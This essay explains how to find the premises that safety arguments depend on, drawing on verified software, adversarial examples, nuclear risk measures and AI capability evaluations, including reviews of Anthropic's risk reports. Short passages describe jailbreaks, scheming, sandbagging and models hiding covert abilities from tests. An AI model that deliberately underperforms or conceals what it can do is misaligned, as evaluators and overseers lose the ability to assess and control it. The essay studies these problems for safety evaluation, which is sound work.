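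Each proof showed that the verified code meets its specification if everything the proof relies on works as described. That includes the operating system, the network, the hardware, the tools that check the proof, and the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the verified program to the rest of the computer. The developers had to write these descriptions by hand. If a description was wrong, the proof was still valid, but it didn't guarantee that the code would meet its specification in practice.

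Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. Several came from simple misunderstandings about the outside world.

| System | What the developers took for granted | What could happen instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | Reading from the network returns a whole request | It returns part of one | The server crashes |
| Verdi | A request contains only what it appears to contain | A user hides an extra command in it | The server carries out the command and later gives wrong answers |
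| Chapar | Each message arrives exactly once | A message arrives twice | An old value overwrites a newer one |
| Chapar | No message gets lost | One message disappears | Users of that server never see the update, and later updates may not appear either |

Chapar shows that a program can have a sound proof and still rest on a wrong description of its network. Its developers proved that the program correctly carried out a published method, which assumes a reliable network. They then connected the program to the network using a protocol that allows messages to go missing or arrive twice.

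MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on these findings, also raises the possibility that a specification may require too little. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a program that counts visitors could meet the specification and still count one visitor twice. Two bugs in IronFleet's verification tools were worse, because they could let incorrect programs pass the check.

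The faulty connecting parts came to only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny share of everything that had to be correct for the proofs to hold. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs there partly because they excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof checker from their study. But mistakes were also likely to collect there. Proof had removed them from the verified code, and millions of people use the common operating systems and report their faults, whereas a few researchers had written the connecting code for a prototype. Because the bugs were concentrated at the boundary, Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at it, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

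Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, as they acknowledge, and the study does not estimate how often verified systems fail. It does suggest checking the list of things the proof assumes when someone says that a program is proved correct.

### Small changes to images

Research on attacks against image-recognition systems contained a premise of this kind for years. In the early 2010s, researchers found that an AI system could label a picture correctly, then mislabel it after a change too small for people to see. Inputs designed to cause mistakes became known as adversarial examples, and many researchers tried to build systems that would resist them.

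Most of this work used the same rules. The attacker receives an ordinary image *x* and may add any change δ whose size, by some mathematical measure, is at most a small number ε. A system is robust on that image if it gives the right label to *x* + δ for every permitted δ. The rules are very pessimistic about changes within the limit, since the system has to withstand the worst one. In many papers the attacker also knows everything about the system. But the rules are optimistic about the limit itself, because a system can pass the test and still fail whenever an attacker makes a bigger change.

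In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep a change undetectable, and could not find a convincing case. Researchers had already written more than fifty papers under roughly this restriction, often giving security as their reason.

A common example in those papers was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Neither method requires knowledge of AI, and both work in any light and from any angle. Wind can also blow a sign over by accident. A car that can deal with a missing stop sign needs some protection other than a better sign detector, and that protection would also help against the subtle attack.

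Real attackers also ignored the limit. Spammers made images from scratch to get past filters. People who illegally streamed boxing matches cropped the picture or filmed a television screen, because their viewers didn't mind an obvious change as long as they could watch the fight. Malware writers could change their programs in any way that kept them working.

The limit was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image one pixel to the side is almost invisible, but the usual measures count it as a large change because nearly every pixel takes a new value. A system could therefore pass the test and still fail on some changes nobody would see.

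The defences sometimes failed even inside the limit. Researchers who claimed robustness had usually tried one method of searching for the worst δ, and a better search could find changes that theirs had missed. By 2018 other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. The inventors had also made the optimistic assumption that their search was good enough.

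Gilmer and colleagues objected that researchers presented work on small changes as evidence of security without checking what attackers could do. They did not object to studying small changes for other reasons, such as understanding how these systems generalise from their training. The results are also still valid, and an attacker who prefers to be subtle will find a robust system harder to fool.

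People who want a chatbot to ignore its safety training write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed for that purpose. They have no reason to stay close to an ordinary request, and can invent a story, switch languages or spread a request over many messages. A developer who claims that a model resists jailbreaks therefore has to say which prompts the claim covers and, if the defence is a filter, whether every conversation passes through it.

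## Methods for finding the premise a conclusion depends on

After the 737 MAX crashes, it was easy to see how much Boeing's analysis had depended on pilots reacting quickly. An analyst can find such a premise before an accident by supposing, one at a time, that each premise is false and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

### Supposing each premise false

In an invented example, a salvage firm plans to lift a sunken ferry out of a harbour with a floating crane. Its engineers argue that the chance of dropping the ferry is below 1 in 100. They assume that the cables are a third weaker than their rating, that the mud grips the ferry harder than in any lift on record, and that the wind will stay light. A reviewer could check their argument as follows.

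1. List the premises, including those the engineers never wrote down.
2. Mark whether the risk would be higher or lower than the engineers calculated if each premise were false.
3. Suppose that one of the optimistic premises is false, and keep the others.
4. Work out the conclusion again, then repeat for the next optimistic premise.
5. Compare the evidence for the premises that made a large difference.

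Unstated premises are the hardest to find. One way to find them is to ask, for each piece of evidence, what else must be true for it to support the claim. Suppose engineers claim that a ferry can be lifted safely, and cite load tests on the lifting points that divers have welded to its hull. The tests support that claim only if the hull is sound, and the engineers never mention the hull.

The reviewer can then set aside the cables and the mud, because errors there almost certainly make the lift safer than the engineers calculated, and focus on the wind and the hull, where errors make it more dangerous. When an argument covers several hazards, as with the pressure in a reactor building, the reviewer has to mark the direction of error separately for each hazard.

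A premise can also be false in more than one way. An assumption of light wind, for example, would be wrong in a stiff breeze or a gale. The reviewer can start with the worst case, which the NRC's glossary of risk terms lists as a bounding analysis. A bounding analysis sets the probability of a human error to 1, whereas a conservative analysis might use a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. If the conclusion holds even in the worst case, the premise needs no further study. Otherwise the reviewer has to estimate how likely the premise is to be false and how much difference that would make.

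Suppose there is a 30% chance that the wind picks up, which would add 0.001 to the chance of dropping the ferry. There is only a 2% chance that the hull has a serious crack, because divers have surveyed it, but a crack would add 0.2. The wind premise is fifteen times as likely to be false, so it may look like the weak point. But it contributes only 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0003, to the risk, while the hull premise contributes 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. The hull matters about 13 times as much, even though the firm has better evidence for it. (This is the total-probability formula that Ord and colleagues used, applied to one premise at a time.)

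The firm can use these figures to decide what to investigate. Halving the doubt about the hull with a second survey would lower the risk by 0.002, while halving the doubt about the wind with a better forecast would lower it by only 0.00015. The reviewer guessed all four inputs, but the chance of a crack would have to be 0.15% instead of 2% for the two premises to matter equally.

### Risk achievement worth

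Nuclear engineers make a similar calculation for pumps, valves and other equipment. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures for it. A component's risk achievement worth, or RAW, is the risk if that component has failed, divided by the baseline risk:

RAW = risk with the component failed ÷ baseline risk.

A component's risk achievement worth is the risk if the component has failed divided by the baseline risk. Its risk reduction worth is the baseline risk divided by the risk if the component never fails. Vesely and colleagues recommended risk achievement worth for deciding which equipment most needs reliable upkeep, and risk reduction worth for deciding which improvements would lower the risk most.

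Replacing "component failed" with "premise false" adapts RAW to an argument. For example, the chance of dropping the ferry might be 0.0007 if the wind stays light and the hull is sound. Adding the risk from cases where either of these doubtful premises is false gives a baseline risk of 0.005.

| Premise | Chance that it is false | Risk if it is false | RAW | Share of baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
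| The wind stays light | 30% | 0.0057 | 1.14 | 6% |
| The hull is sound | 2% | 0.201 | 40 | 80% |

If the hull has a crack, the risk is far above the engineers' limit of 1 in 100, whatever the weather. The conclusion therefore depends on the hull premise rather than the wind premise.

RAW doesn't depend much on how likely a premise is to be false, so it can be huge for a premise that nobody has reason to doubt. For example, the firm also assumes that no aircraft will hit the crane during the lift. A crash would make dropping the ferry almost certain, so that premise has a RAW of about 200, but it would be silly to investigate it. The last column of the table shows what engineers call Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the premise were certainly true. It reflects both how likely the premise is to be false and the consequences if it is.

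Some nuclear plants use cut-offs to decide which equipment is important. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter of advice to the NRC, gives an example. Equipment falls in the top category if its RAW is above 100, if its share of the risk is above 10%, or if its RAW is above 2 and its share is above 0.5%. That rule would put the hull premise in the top category but not the wind premise. The committee considered such definitions somewhat arbitrary and noted that nobody knew how the choice of cut-offs related to the risk of reactor damage.

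It also warned that an incomplete study of a plant's risks, such as one that handles fires or human mistakes poorly, distorts these measures. A premise missing from the reviewer's list gets no score. But the method can expose a number that deserves more attention, such as the tiny probability that the Therac-25's analysts assigned to the computer selecting the wrong energy. If they had set it to 1 and recalculated, they would have had to ask what else could stop the beam.

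### When no single premise carries the conclusion

Supposing premises false one at a time can miss a serious weakness. If a hospital has two backup generators and either one can keep the lights on during a power cut, the conclusion that the lights will stay on doesn't depend on "the first generator starts" or "the second generator starts" alone. But the hospital goes dark if both premises are false. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly noted that a group of equipment can be important to safety even when no single item in it is.

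Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause an accident. In an example from the NRC's glossary, a reactor loses emergency cooling if the outside power supply and all the diesel generators fail. Pump failures are not part of this minimal set, because the electric cooling pumps stop without power whether or not they are faulty.

In an argument, a minimal cut set is a group of premises that would overturn the conclusion if all of them were false, but not if even one of them were true. A load-bearing premise is a minimal cut set with only one premise. An argument with 30 premises has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a reviewer can't examine them all by hand. Asking what single event would make several premises false is quicker. For example, if two generators share a fuel tank, one delivery of bad diesel would falsify both the premise that the first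 will run and the premise that the second will.

A long argument can also be doubtful because of small doubts about many premises. If a conclusion needs 30 premises and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, there is a 26% chance that at least one is false. Halving the doubt about any one premise lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point. No single premise deserves most of the attention in this case, and the arguer would do better to find a shorter argument or a second one with different premises.

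### Checking assumptions in plans and intelligence reports

Military planners have used a similar test since around 1990. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army. In this method, an assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan. Dewar's later book of the same name calls such assumptions "load-bearing". Planners look for load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them false within the period the plan covers.

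Dewar explains the difference between load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions with a plan for a romantic dinner. The plan fails if the other person isn't free, so the assumption that they are free is load-bearing. That assumption is also vulnerable on a first date, but it is probably safe on your spouse's birthday. In the ferry example, the first property corresponds to how much the risk rises if a premise is false, and the second to how likely the premise is to be false.

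Planners then respond to the vulnerable assumptions in three ways. They choose signposts, which are warnings that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain for a dinner on the patio. They take shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold, such as booking the table. They take hedging actions in case it fails, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if their own is unreliable. The salvage firm could similarly watch the hull for new leaks, brace it before the lift and keep other boats well away.

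Dewar suggests finding unstated assumptions by giving outsiders a list with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." An outsider may then add an assumption that seems obvious to them but that the planners overlooked. In 2000 his team pointed out that a manufacturer's plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar reports that the method typically uncovers at least one or two such assumptions.

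These are the developers' own anecdotes, and they don't show how many assumptions the method missed. The 1993 report conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works. It proposed judging a method by whether planners find it useful, which is a much weaker test.

Intelligence analysts have a similar exercise, the key assumptions check, described in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. An analyst writes down all the premises of the current view of a problem, challenges each one, and keeps only those that must be true for the view to hold. *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates this with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators narrowed their idea of the suspect too early. Many people expected a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two black males in a blue car.

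There is little evidence about how well these methods work. Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American intelligence agencies had increased their use of such techniques without routinely measuring the effect. The few relevant experiments gave mixed results. In one study, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a different experiment, a method of comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

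Artner and colleagues also reviewed a small sample of intelligence papers. Those that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. But according to RAND's summary, some of their key assumptions were still unclear to readers. The techniques may not have caused the difference, since analysts who chose to use them may have been more thorough anyway.

### Looking for defeaters

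A defeater is a specific reason a premise, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. In eliminative argumentation, engineers build confidence in a claim by listing its defeaters and ruling them out, instead of just collecting evidence for it.

Suppose the salvage firm argues that the hull is sound because divers saw no cracks. One defeater challenges the claim directly, since there may be a crack in the part of the hull buried in mud. Another challenges the evidence, since the water may have been too murky for the divers to see cracks. A third challenges the step from the evidence to the claim, since a hull that is sound on the seabed might still break when the crane bends it. This third kind is especially useful for exposing unstated premises, in this case that lifting the ferry won't damage it.

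This kind of defeater is harder to notice if nobody has written down why the evidence supports the claim, because a reader has to work out the missing premises before checking them. Feakins and colleagues found such a gap in a published template for AI safety cases. The template gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two.

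Engineers using eliminative argumentation can report how many of the identified defeaters they have ruled out. This count is a useful record of progress but a poor measure of safety. Even if they have ruled out nine of ten, the remaining one may be enough to defeat the conclusion, and there may be others they have not identified.

Assurance 2.0, a more recent approach to safety cases, also has engineers look for defeaters. Slides from NCC Group (2024), a consultancy whose engineers helped develop it, treat doubts as potential defeaters and call for assessing their likelihood and consequences. They also propose a "conservative sum of doubts". If a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false. This limit doesn't assume the claims are independent, so it holds even when one mistake could affect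 several of them. The slides present such calculations as a way to explore trade-offs, not to reach a verdict.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model could not give significant help with cyberattacks. Confidence in the argument was hard to quantify, but trying to quantify it helped improve the argument. The paper also proposed a way to choose which defeaters to investigate first, and used language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. These models may make related mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, because language models often share training data.

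### Formulas that score confidence

Some researchers have proposed formulas that combine judgements about many pieces of evidence into one score for a whole safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) tested twelve of these techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They looked for cases in which each technique gave an implausible answer, building them from the inventors' own examples so that nobody could blame the results on odd choices of weights. They found such cases for nine techniques and had no suitable worked example to start from for the other three.

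In six of the techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide bad or missing evidence for others. One counterexample was an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway cut the score for the evidence on one hazard from 0.8 to 0.05, as might happen if a check went badly. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the technique.

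Relabelling 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard then lowered the score to 0.079 and made the argument unacceptable, even though neither the system nor the evidence had changed. Analysts divide up hazards partly according to taste, so the division shouldn't affect the result this much.

Another technique scored the claim "system S is safe" based partly on an analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. At 99.9% confidence in the list, the score was 90.0%. At 0.1%, it was still 86.4%, although an analyst with almost no trust in the list would have no reason to be that confident in the system. A third technique gave two systems the same result even though one carried about a million times the risk of the other, because it considered the frequency and severity of failures separately. One system had frequent minor failures and rare disasters, while the other had frequent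 disasters.

The inventors offered little evidence that their scores were accurate. They compared one technique's results with the judgements of 31 master's students. For another, they surveyed 21 safety experts, of whom 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Neither study compared scores with what later happened to real systems.

A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often it fails. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still be useful, but argue that its supporters have to demonstrate this, for instance by showing that different analysts reach similar scores and that systems with low scores have more accidents. Until then, Graydon and Holloway see no good reason to rely on these scores when deciding whether to put a dangerous system into service.

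Limits like the sum of doubts avoid some of these problems. If a system is safe only when engineers have controlled all 21 hazards, the chance that they have controlled them all can't be higher than the chance that they have controlled any one of them. If we read the scores as probabilities, a 0.05 for one hazard limits the whole argument to 0.05, however good the other evidence is. But these limits can be too weak to use. If twenty claims each have a 20% doubt, the doubts add up to 400%, so the sum no longer guarantees anything.

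Graydon and Holloway advise readers to test any new technique on extreme cases first. The same advice applies to the ferry calculation, whose probabilities are also guesses. The calculation can show which premise to investigate, but it would be poor evidence that the risk is exactly 0.005.

### Who should look for the premise

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before, but missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so they had treated the safety case as paperwork.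 The main contractor had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what their writers already believe. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She prefers traditional hazard analysis, in which engineers try to show that a system is *unsafe*.

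Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues suggested that people assessing AI systems should review a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that using two opposing documents would fail for AI.

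Evidence about appointed critics is a better reason for doubt. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which assigning a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. OpenAI's practice of having a colleague write a dissenting report on each safety case could have the same effect if the training team treats answering it as a formality. A critic with a specific task, such as finding the premise whose failure would raise the risk most, may be harder to dismiss, though these studies don't test that. Outside critics, such as the AI evaluation group METR, also have less reason than company staff to want a system released.

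Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues describe him as objecting that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that in established safety engineering, developers are supposed to collect evidence about risk for the safety case throughout a system's development. They blame AI developers who write the argument only when the model is finished.

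A well-made safety case makes a weak premise easier to find because it states its argument explicitly. SRI, an American research institute, considers this the main thing safety cases add to older methods of certification. Under those methods, a standard specifies what evidence engineers must produce, but readers may have to guess why that evidence would be enough. When engineers write out the argument, a critic can suppose each premise false in turn.

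Feakins and colleagues also think that writing the argument helps engineers find gaps in their own work. This is most useful while they can still change the design. For example, a salvage firm that learns early how much depends on the hull can brace it. If the firm learns this only after the crane is in place, it will be more tempted to trust the divers' first survey.

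## Arguments that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

A developer that cannot be sure how an AI model will behave can still argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. This is the inability argument from Clymer and colleagues' templates. The developer usually starts by naming a harm, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon, and works out which abilities the harm requires, such as spotting what went wrong in a failed laboratory procedure. It then tests the model for those abilities under conditions that help the model succeed. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it can't cause the harm.

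The argument is that any model that could cause the harm would have a certain ability, any model with that ability would pass the test, and this model didn't pass. If those premises are true, this model can't cause the harm.

Developers build caution into the tests in several ways. They often use a proxy, an easier task that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, because the real task would take months or be too dangerous to try. They give the model extra help, such as software tools, repeated attempts or training that stops it from refusing. They also set the threshold below the level of ability they fear. Each choice reduces the chance of missing a danger but makes false alarms more likely.

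The developer still has to assume that the tests drew out the model's full ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 200 tries. Testers who give it ten tries have about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, but a user who makes 1,000 tries and can recognise a success has a 99% chance of getting one. The user may also find a better prompt or tool than the testers did.

Another premise is that no model gains the dangerous ability before it can do the supposedly easier proxy task. AI models can sometimes easily do what people find hard, so a task that looks easier to a human tester may not be easier for the model. The developer also assumes that no other route leads to the harm. A model that can't design a pathogen might still help someone trick a laboratory into sending them one. Generous tests of one route leave no margin for an untested route, just as the chemical company's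 calculation for its gas leak left none for its storage tank.

Choosing easier tasks as a precaution also makes a test saturate sooner, meaning that models solve nearly all of its tasks. Failing an easy task is good evidence that a model can't do a hard one. Once a model saturates the test, the developer loses that evidence, even though success on easy tasks shows very little about whether the model is dangerous.

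### Assuming the worst about a model's aims

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) applies inability arguments to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A developer could argue that its model is unable to scheme, or that the model couldn't do serious harm by scheming. Both arguments allow that the model may be misaligned, meaning that it has such aims. Neither relies on the model's good intentions, so the conclusion that it is safe depends on what the model is unable to do.

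If a model may be misaligned, it is harder to defend the premise that it did its best on the tests. A misaligned model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, because a low score could get it released or leave it under lighter supervision. A developer is selectively pessimistic if it assumes hostile aims when it lists the dangers but reads the test scores as if the model had done its best. Balesni and colleagues set out the assumptions behind each argument and conceded that developers could not yet confidently satisfy many of them.

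### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to being able to fully automate research in a field such as energy, weapons or AI itself. The fear is that automation could speed up such research so much that power shifts suddenly within or between countries, or that people lose control of the technology. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low".

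The argument was cautious in several respects. Anthropic compared the model with an entry-level researcher, not with its whole research staff. It considered both what the model could already do and what it could do after three months of improvements to the software around it. It also used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, because it understands AI research best.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
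|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems from a public test | Solved about 21 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, by Anthropic's count |
| Pace of improvement from one model to the next | Roughly steady, but with low confidence |

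The second set of research tasks had a deliberately low threshold, and the model crossed it. Anthropic still concluded from other evidence that the model was below entry level. The test no longer supported that conclusion, but the conclusion may well have been right, since passing an easy test doesn't prove that a model can do the job.

In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR found that Anthropic's argument relied mainly on a staff survey because most of the tests were saturated. Anthropic had asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

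Someone who put the chance that the model met the threshold at 1 in 1,000 would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. The sixteen respondents could all have ticked it while believing that the model had almost an even chance of meeting the threshold. Anthropic had deliberately set the threshold low, so a 45% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher isn't a 45% chance of catastrophe. But the company inferred very low risk from the model's failure to meet the threshold, and gave no estimate of the risk if the model did meet it. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

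Five of the 16 survey respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but thought people might be less willing to imply a high risk in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that made the model look too weak.

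One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and stated in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for the correction. METR also noted in the original review that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was.

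The wording of the survey may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its opening line told staff Anthropic would use it as a main input in ruling the next safety level in or out. The crucial question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. Some respondents had used earlier versions of the model, not the final one.

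METR also listed the small sample as a weakness, though a minor one. A larger sample would not fix the other problems, because they affect everyone who takes the survey. A hundred colleagues who read the same leading question after trying the same early version could all make the same mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

### From AI research to every other field

Even a perfect survey would have covered only AI research, while Anthropic's conclusion was about automated research in any field. METR thought AI research would probably become risky earlier than other fields, but said Anthropic needed to argue for this explicitly. The company could, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields, or run trials of how much models help those experts. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component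 of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that people who rely on a simplification should show that it is "true enough" for the decision at hand.

Models may not always be able to automate AI research before other dangerous work. Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 might be approaching an entry-level researcher's ability on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, but according to its staff, the model couldn't manage vague, week-long projects and set priorities. If dangerous work in some other field consists mostly of well-defined tasks, a model could automate that work before it could replace an AI researcher.

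The February report also gave a higher rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", to the danger that models would help people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The two ratings are consistent because helping experts is a different harm from automating their whole field. A model can be dangerous in a field long before it can automate all the research there.

METR's other objection was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. The danger in question came from very rapid progress, which could happen while people still had work to do. METR gave the example of AI doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans choose the direction of research. Suppose choosing directions takes a tenth of a project's time, and AI makes everything else almost instantaneous. The project then takes about a tenth as long, even though the model can't replace the people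 in charge. In practice, experiments would still need time on expensive computers, so the gain would be smaller.

The survey itself gave some evidence of acceleration. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR's doubts about self-reports apply to these figures too, and doubling one person's output doesn't double a company's pace. But if the staff's judgement is good enough to rule out replacement, it is also some evidence that the model was speeding up their work.

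### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. In its summary of the original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded instead by its own evaluation of the model and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. Anthropic had also given METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which helped but weren't enough alone.

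A weak argument can still have a true conclusion. Finding a flaw in the argument removes a reason to believe the conclusion, but doesn't provide a reason to reject it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research. A survey is 95% likely to give a reassuring result if the model can't, but because of its wording, it is 60% likely to do so even if the model can. A reassuring result then lowers the reader's estimate only to 6.6%. Months of public use with no report of automated research are 99% likely if the model can't do it and 10% likely if it can, which lowers the estimate further, to 0.7%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reader could agree with a company's conclusion while giving its main evidence little weight.

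Evidence from public use that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on the premise that somebody would notice the capability and report it. This is plausible for a popular model, since many users are trying to get as much out of it as they can. But the evidence is available only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model, and there is none for a model that only the company's own staff use.

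### Anthropic's argument in August

Anthropic's tests soon became even less useful. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the card, the model beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's automated research tests. Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace research staff, especially senior ones, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

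Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used an updated threshold for automated AI research, which Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The threshold is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by automating AI research. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a possible early warning of the outcome it fears most, a year of AI progress equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion.

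A threshold based on pace addresses METR's objection about acceleration, because progress could double in speed while human researchers still had plenty to do. Anthropic also looked for evidence in other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and weapons development. Mowshowitz reports that the robotics estimate of a 10% acceleration came from one interviewee, and that physical laboratory work was still limiting the effect in biotechnology. This evidence is thin, but it partly tests the premise that AI research comes first.

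To replace the saturated tests, Anthropic introduced CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and a newer internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so these scores probably understate the share of all such problems the models could diagnose. But CoBench doesn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving, which is also part of a researcher's job.

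In the public report, Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

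An evaluator may report that a model has "not yet" crossed a capability threshold whether their best guess puts it just below the threshold or far below. Only a guess far below is strong evidence that the model hasn't crossed it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic had set the threshold far below the level of R&D acceleration it most feared.

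The August report also contains an inability argument about models with bad aims. It begins with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence is that models did badly in tests of disguising their actions and of reasoning without revealing it in their written working. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise such tests and hide what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The premise is easy to find because Anthropic stated it first and listed its possible failure among the argument's limitations.

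Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so public use can't show whether the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Public use was METR's most informative evidence about Opus 4.6. That kind of evidence is missing for Model 2, which Anthropic considers more capable than its best public model at the time.

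### Evidence to replace saturated tests

Evaluators can write harder tests, but this is difficult to keep up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR analysis of public models, finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Open-ended tasks with no maximum score take longer to saturate. For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published in September, METR (2026) had the model carry out open-ended research and write a report, and also set it a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But these tests only supplemented scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with one of Anthropic's staff.

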